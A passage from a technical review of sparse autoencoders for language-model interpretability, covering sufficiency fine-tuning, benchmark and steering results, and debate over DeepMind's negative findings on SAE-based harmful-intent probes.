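Karvonen found more signs of a shared error. He took a TopK SAE with 80 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and tried several cheaper repairs. One left the SAE alone and passed its reconstruction through a small linear correction,

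$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices like those in LoRA. Another used a small MLP in place of $UV$. Each achieved roughly 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole SAE. But when he added either one to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned, it brought almost no further improvement.

Suppose the SAE raises cross-entropy by 0.10, fine-tuning removes 0.04 of that, and the linear correction on its own would remove about 0.024. If the two methods fixed separate problems, using both would leave an increase of 0.036. Karvonen's result corresponds to an increase still close to 0.06, which suggests that both methods correct the same error.

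Karvonen also trained LoRA adapters on the SAE's own weights, and adapters of rank 2 captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. The SAE's decoder has about 151 million parameters, while a rank-2 change to it has about 136,000. Such a change can shift all 65,000 decoder directions, but only within one shared plane, so the SAE cannot learn thousands of new directions from it. He concludes that much of the error has a simple, easily correctable source.

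The error is probably not just that reconstructions are too short. Lengthening every reconstruction by the same factor would mean lengthening thousands of decoder vectors that point in different directions, which a rank-2 update can't do. Gurnee also found that shortening activations in GPT-2 barely affected its output.

### A shared error or a shared limit

Gains may also fail to add up because a code with 80 active features leaves out information that no method can restore. If fine-tuning already comes close to the best result possible with such a code, a second method will add little, whether the errors that fine-tuning fixed had one cause or many.

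The linear correction is a clear case. Since $\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$, the corrected output is

$$y = (I + UV)W_d\,z + (I + UV)\,b_d ,$$

which is the output of an ordinary SAE with a different decoder and offset. Full fine-tuning can learn that decoder directly. If it has converged, and nothing else constrains the decoder, the linear correction has nothing to add. The failure of the MLP is more informative, because a decoder can't imitate a nonlinear correction, but it too could only work with what the code contains.

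Karvonen's test started from a fully fine-tuned SAE, where both explanations predict no further gain. A better test would combine two weak repairs that each achieve about half the gain alone. The combination should do little better than either repair if both fix the same error, but clearly better if they fix different errors but have the same upper limit.

Other results suggest that the methods do not all reach the same limit. Chen and colleagues' end-to-end SAE on Llama reached a lower loss than their adapters did. With 20 active features, Karvonen's end-to-end SAE also did better than his fine-tuned one. Training on the output from the start may have found features that a later correction could not add. Even where Karvonen's two methods reached similar losses, their SAEs differed on feature benchmarks, which suggests that similar losses need not come from the same features.

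The rank-2 result is the best evidence for a shared error, because a common limit doesn't explain why such a small change achieves so much. It supports a simple cause for a little over half of the gain from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removes 40% of the cross-entropy increase, that cause would account for somewhat more than 20% of the increase.

It is still unclear what the error consists of. For a fixed set of codes, the decoder that minimizes squared error also minimizes $e^\top G\,e$ for any matrix $G$ that weights errors the same way on every token, because least squares already fits each direction as well as the codes allow. Improving the decoder can therefore help only if ordinary training left it short of its optimum, if the weighting varies between tokens, or if the errors are too large for the quadratic approximation. The second condition holds in language models, since the Fisher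 matrix depends on the activation.

If a simple correction improves an SAE, that is also weak evidence that its original features were good. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained linear maps that worked well on an MLP's own neurons, so this kind of correction can work without learned features. An SAE that improves after a similar correction might have good features, or the correction might help many kinds of sparse code.

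### A repair with the codes held fixed

*ScopeSAE* fine-tuned the decoder to find out why the reconstructions predicted text better than the original activations, but the result is also relevant here. With the encoder frozen, the decoder was trained for 20 million tokens on squared error plus 0.1 times the KL divergence. The divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the improvement in prediction disappeared.

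*ScopeSAE* attributes the improvement to decoder directions that favour the prediction, which its choice of layers makes possible. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a KL term penalizes any departure from the original predictions, including a helpful one, and so would tend to remove the improvement whatever its cause.

Because the encoder was fixed, the codes held exactly as much information after fine-tuning as before, yet the KL divergence fell by 80%. Most of the departure from the original predictions was therefore due to decoding error rather than missing information. This test isolates decoding error better than Karvonen's full fine-tune, which could change which features were active as well as their directions.

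The error was also systematic. ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered cross-entropy by 0.44 on tokens where the original model's top prediction was right, and raised it by 0.14 where that prediction was wrong. This would happen if the reconstructions made the model more confident in what it already predicted. A decoder can reduce that kind of error without learning a new feature.

But ScopeSAE had an unusually large error to correct. Fine-tuning mainly brought its KL divergence down to about that of an ordinary TopK SAE, which had a divergence of 109 without fine-tuning. This does not show that the remaining divergence of about 100 can be corrected. The comparison also lacks a decoder trained for the same 20 million tokens on squared error alone, which would show how much of the change came from the KL term.

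If training measured KL divergence on the same scale as the results, the loss started with a KL term of about 49.5 and a squared-error term of about 0.24. Karvonen's rule would have given the two terms equal weight. The large fall in KL divergence may therefore have come with worse reconstruction than his method would allow.

### What the repairs leave behind

Karvonen's fine-tuning leaves 50% to 80% of the cross-entropy increase, and Chen and colleagues' adaptation leaves 45% to 70%. Missing features are a natural explanation for much of this, but the usual evidence on SAE errors doesn't separate them from correctable errors. The linear error that Engels and colleagues predicted from the original activation can include both kinds, because their linear map can use information that the SAE has discarded. In the opening example, the errors $(0,\ 0.2a_2)$ and $(0,\ a_2)$ are both linear functions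 of the activation, but only the first can be repaired, because a repair has access only to the reconstruction.

Other results point more directly to missing features. Engels and colleagues found that the linear error shrinks in wider SAEs. They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features were somewhat easier to interpret. A difference in length alone does not explain the linear part, since its cosine similarity with the activation was only about 0.5.

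Poor encoding seems to explain little of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and used a slower algorithm to search for a better code for each activation, with the same number of active features. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part of the error.

Training on narrower text gives similar evidence. *Resurrecting the Salmon* interprets the larger linear error of general-purpose SAEs on clinical text as structure their dictionaries could have represented but did not, because those dictionaries had to cover many other subjects. An SAE trained only on clinical text can use its features for that text. A short fine-tune on general text would probably not add thousands of medical features to a dictionary that lacks them.

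How much such omissions affect a model's output is still an open question, one of several that McDougall and colleagues hope Gemma Scope 2 will help answer. One test would be to apply the same KL fine-tune to SAEs of increasing width, keeping the number of active features fixed. If the cross-entropy increase remaining after fine-tuning kept shrinking with width, missing features would account for that part of the shortfall. If it levelled off, the cause would more likely be either the limit on active features or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't represent.

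## Whether sufficient features are easier to interpret and use

A smaller cross-entropy increase helps little in understanding or controlling a model unless the SAE's features also become clearer or more useful. Several studies have compared the features that different training losses produce, and no loss does best on every test.

### How easily people and models can explain the features

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can explain a feature. Braun and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo five texts that strongly activate a feature and asked it to explain the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on 20 strongly activating texts. They scored about 200 features from each SAE. The table gives the average score of the SAE with later-layer terms minus that of the local SAE, with 95% confidence intervals.

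| Layer of GPT-2 Small | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

In the last column, the local SAEs had about twice as many active features per token (L0). At layers 2 and 6, the new loss has no advantage when L0 is similar, so it seems to help there by allowing a sparser code rather than by finding clearer features at the same sparsity. Layer 10 doesn't fit this explanation, since the local SAE had more than twice as many active features there and still scored about as well.

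This comparison leaves out end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the output alone. Olmo and colleagues included them in a blind test on GPT-2 Small, where three people read texts that activated a feature and judged whether the feature had a single meaning. Based on 384 samples across four layers, they rated gradient SAEs and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable, and end-to-end SAEs slightly less so.

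Transcoders have the clearest advantage. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoder features had higher interpretability scores than SAE features, generally even at the same reconstruction loss, and that the scores varied less from feature to feature.

A feature that is easy to explain may still not be one the model uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this with a model whose true features are known, because its MLP computes

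$$y = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

The transcoder did better on every measure than an SAE trained on the output $y$, even though the SAE had an easier task and could learn a dictionary equal to $V_{\text{out}}$. This held with 4 or 16 active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. One possible reason is that the transcoder has to find both the directions that activate each feature and the directions the feature writes to, so fewer wrong solutions fit. But this MLP has the same form as a transcoder, so the test probably favours transcoders more than a test on an ordinary MLP would.

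### Scores on SAEBench

*SAEBench* (2025) collects tests of how useful an SAE's features are. *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on one or a few features to recognize a concept, such as the topic of a text. A high score means a few features are enough to identify the concept. *RAVEL* tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of something without changing the others. For example, an intervention might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

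*Spurious-correlation removal* starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as one that uses a person's gender to predict their profession. The researcher removes the features for the cue and checks whether the classifier improves. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features for one concept, which should make the classifier for that concept less accurate without affecting the classifiers for other concepts.

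Karvonen took SAEs that the benchmark's developers had trained on Gemma-2-2B and fine-tuned them with KL divergence for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at spurious-correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. TopK SAEs changed less and mostly in the opposite direction, improving on the last two tests and getting worse on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more to gain because they reconstruct activations less accurately and underestimate feature values. That could explain why they improved more on some tests, but not why they got worse on others.

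SAEs that Karvonen trained with KL divergence from the start did notably worse than the others on RAVEL and both removal tests, even though their cross-entropy was similar. They also did worse on *feature absorption*, which occurs when a general feature stays inactive where it should be active because a more specific feature activates in its place.

He suspects the cause is training on consecutive tokens, which resemble one another, instead of shuffled activations. This is doubtful, because the local SAEs in the comparison were trained on the same text in the same order, and a batch 16 times as large, which mixes more texts, made little difference when he tried it in fine-tuning. He also suggests that end-to-end features may be closer to the model's own computation but harder to interpret with current tests. The benchmark can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the features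 are worse.

Chen and colleagues, who adapted the model and left the SAE unchanged, report small improvements on three of the five tests they used.

| Test | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious-correlation removal (average) | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (average) | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
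| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

Sparse probing uses only the feature values, so the improvement there can't come from later layers making better use of the reconstruction. Adapters in the layers before the SAE must have changed the activations it encodes. This suggests that the adapted model is easier to describe with this SAE, but it doesn't show that more sufficient features describe the original model better.

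Adaptation did improve the model's task performance with the SAE in place. Inserting the SAE lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 49.3% to 44.2%, and the adapters raised it to 45.8%. On HellaSwag, the SAE lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 50.9%, and the adapters raised it to 52.1%. In both cases, the adapters recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy.

Deshpande's decoder-preserving loss did not improve sparse probing. On Pythia-160M, he trained classifiers for 60 families of concepts on five features each and measured their AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The average was 0.004 lower than with an ordinary SAE (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower). The comparison covers only one pair of SAEs, so it doesn't establish that the loss is generally harmful. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since the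 loss doesn't encourage a concept to occupy only a few features.

Features can also become more useful while reconstruction gets worse. *SAEBench* reports that Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts far better than other SAEs despite slightly worse reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that a small set of features has to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

Small differences on these tests deserve caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that nobody knows a language model's true features, so the tests are only proxies for an SAE's quality. If a proxy is noisy, researchers may adopt changes that don't help and overlook some that do.

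### Steering

A researcher can steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation. Olmo and colleagues compared gradient SAEs with TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature, they multiplied the decoder direction by the model's final matrix to find the tokens the feature should make more likely. They then added the direction to activations from arbitrary texts and measured how much more likely those tokens became.

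The average increase was more than five times as large with gradient SAEs, and other tokens gained less probability. The strongest features had similar effects in both kinds of SAE. The averages differed because fewer of the gradient SAE's features had no effect on the tokens they pointed to.

This result is promising, but the gradient rule activates features with a large estimated effect on the next token, so the test partly measures what the rule selects for. The researchers also leave open whether control over individual tokens extends to topics or behaviour. Chen and colleagues chose not to use this test because the recommended practice is to compare the likelihood of whole texts that do and don't show the intended behaviour.

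In their own test, they steered with features for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. Steering raised the likelihood of texts on each feature's topic by 0.4 to 2.5 points more in the adapted model than in the original, on a scale where the original likelihoods run from 0 to 100. Unrelated texts became no more likely, within the margin of error.

Sufficiency matters less for steering than for running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, because a researcher can steer by adding a feature's direction to the original activation, which keeps everything the SAE failed to capture. Training an SAE to preserve the model's output also doesn't guarantee directions with strong effects. End-to-end features had the weakest effects in Lee and Heimersheim's comparison.

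### Features for concepts and features for functions

Some features may strongly affect the output and still be poor tools for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The study used ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

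They found the concept features with RAVEL, by searching for features that control which country the model assigns to a city. To find the function features, they used four tasks that the model has to solve from the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, looking up a label, applying a rule about invented words, and translating. A function feature had to be active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever words they contained. Each combination of task and SAE yielded between 4 and 78 function features, none of which were among the concept features for the same SAE.

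The function features affected behaviour. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE's code reduced accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at about 94% on average.

Hoang and colleagues tested whether each feature always changes the output in the same direction by comparing the logits from the full reconstruction with those from the reconstruction without that feature, on up to 64 texts. Of the 239 function features across all tasks and SAEs, only three affected the logits in a consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. This makes sense, because copying "apple" should raise different logits from copying "car".

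Concept features more often had a simple, low-dimensional pattern of effects. Among those with enough data, 14% had one in the ReLU SAE, 30% in the Matryoshka SAE and 36% in the TopK SAE. But a single consistent direction was also rare among concept features, with 25 cases among more than 10,000 features.

An output-based loss depends on how much the predictions change, not whether the same tokens change each time. It should therefore preserve a function feature that contributes little to the activation but affects many predictions. Sparse probing, RAVEL and the removal tests mainly assess concept features, so an SAE that devoted more of its features to functions could preserve behaviour well and still score poorly on SAEBench. This would fit Karvonen's results for end-to-end training.

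This is a conjecture, since Hoang and colleagues did not test an SAE trained on the output. Concept features also change predictions, so an output loss would also penalize losing them. The function features in the study came from SAEs trained on reconstruction, so local training already finds some of them. Counting both kinds of feature in local and end-to-end SAEs at the same L0 would show whether the loss changes the proportion of each.

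### Negative results on practical tasks

A broader concern is that SAEs may not be useful enough for the choice of loss to matter. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for a task that people care about apart from interpretability and on which SAEs might beat simpler methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

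They found that classifiers with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on new ones than an ordinary linear probe on the activations, which had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. They had expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to work better on new datasets and jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental cues.

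Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs for probing, steering and making a model forget information. Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They advised those who continued with it to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practice. Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

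Better sufficiency would address only part of this failure. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation performed worse by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction was therefore missing some information, which a better loss might preserve. An output loss would preserve it only if harmful intent affected the model's predictions on the training text, so the choice of text matters too. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the performance drop on new prompts to 0.039.

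Most of the information was still in the reconstruction, but a few features did not capture it as well as the linear probe did. The team could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it. In either case, none of the sufficiency losses directly rewards putting a concept into one feature. If the concept is spread over 50 features that together determine the output, a five-feature classifier can fail even when the SAE is sufficient.

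### Replies to the negative results

Marks, who led the *Sparse Feature Circuits* paper, replied that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect set of features might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. In his view, a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't really an interpretability method, so its success is more informative about when interpretability is needed than about SAEs.

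He thinks a fairer test is to have a person inspect the features and remove those that a classifier should not use. He and his colleagues removed gender features from a profession classifier this way, without any data that separated gender from profession. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the example weaker evidence. Another participant doubted that data of this kind would often be unavailable in practice, given how much effort interpretability requires.

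The Google DeepMind side answered that its change of view rested on many results, not just this experiment. It argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should be easier to find. Both sides largely agreed that SAEs resemble clustering methods, which find useful patterns but not necessarily the model's true units.

### Uses that need sufficiency and uses that may not

SAEs did help the Google DeepMind team find flaws in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences between the datasets, which probably also made the linear probe work better on new prompts. Other researchers have found such problems without SAEs, by looking at the texts on which a linear probe is most active.

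The team did not need a sufficient code to find the question-mark feature, because the feature only had to give them a hypothesis they could check by reading the data. The same applies to finding a concept or looking for possible causes of a strange answer. An SAE that misses half of what the model uses may still point researchers to something true. Marks argues that even vague, approximate interpretability should already be useful if interpretability is ever going to be.

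Tracing a whole computation is different, because anything missing from the features may be the step that matters. Karvonen argues that a smaller reconstruction error lowers this risk. Claims that something is absent also require sufficient features. Finding no deception feature among those that affect an answer is weak evidence that deception is absent if much of the answer depends on the reconstruction error. Marks suggests that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. Poor sufficiency is a serious failure for such a plan.

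The case for sufficiency training is therefore strongest in circuit analysis, but there is little direct evidence. Karvonen did not evaluate circuits, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their method helps find more faithful circuits, leaving that to later work. Braun and colleagues' experiment on subject-verb agreement is the closest to a direct test, and its results were inconclusive.
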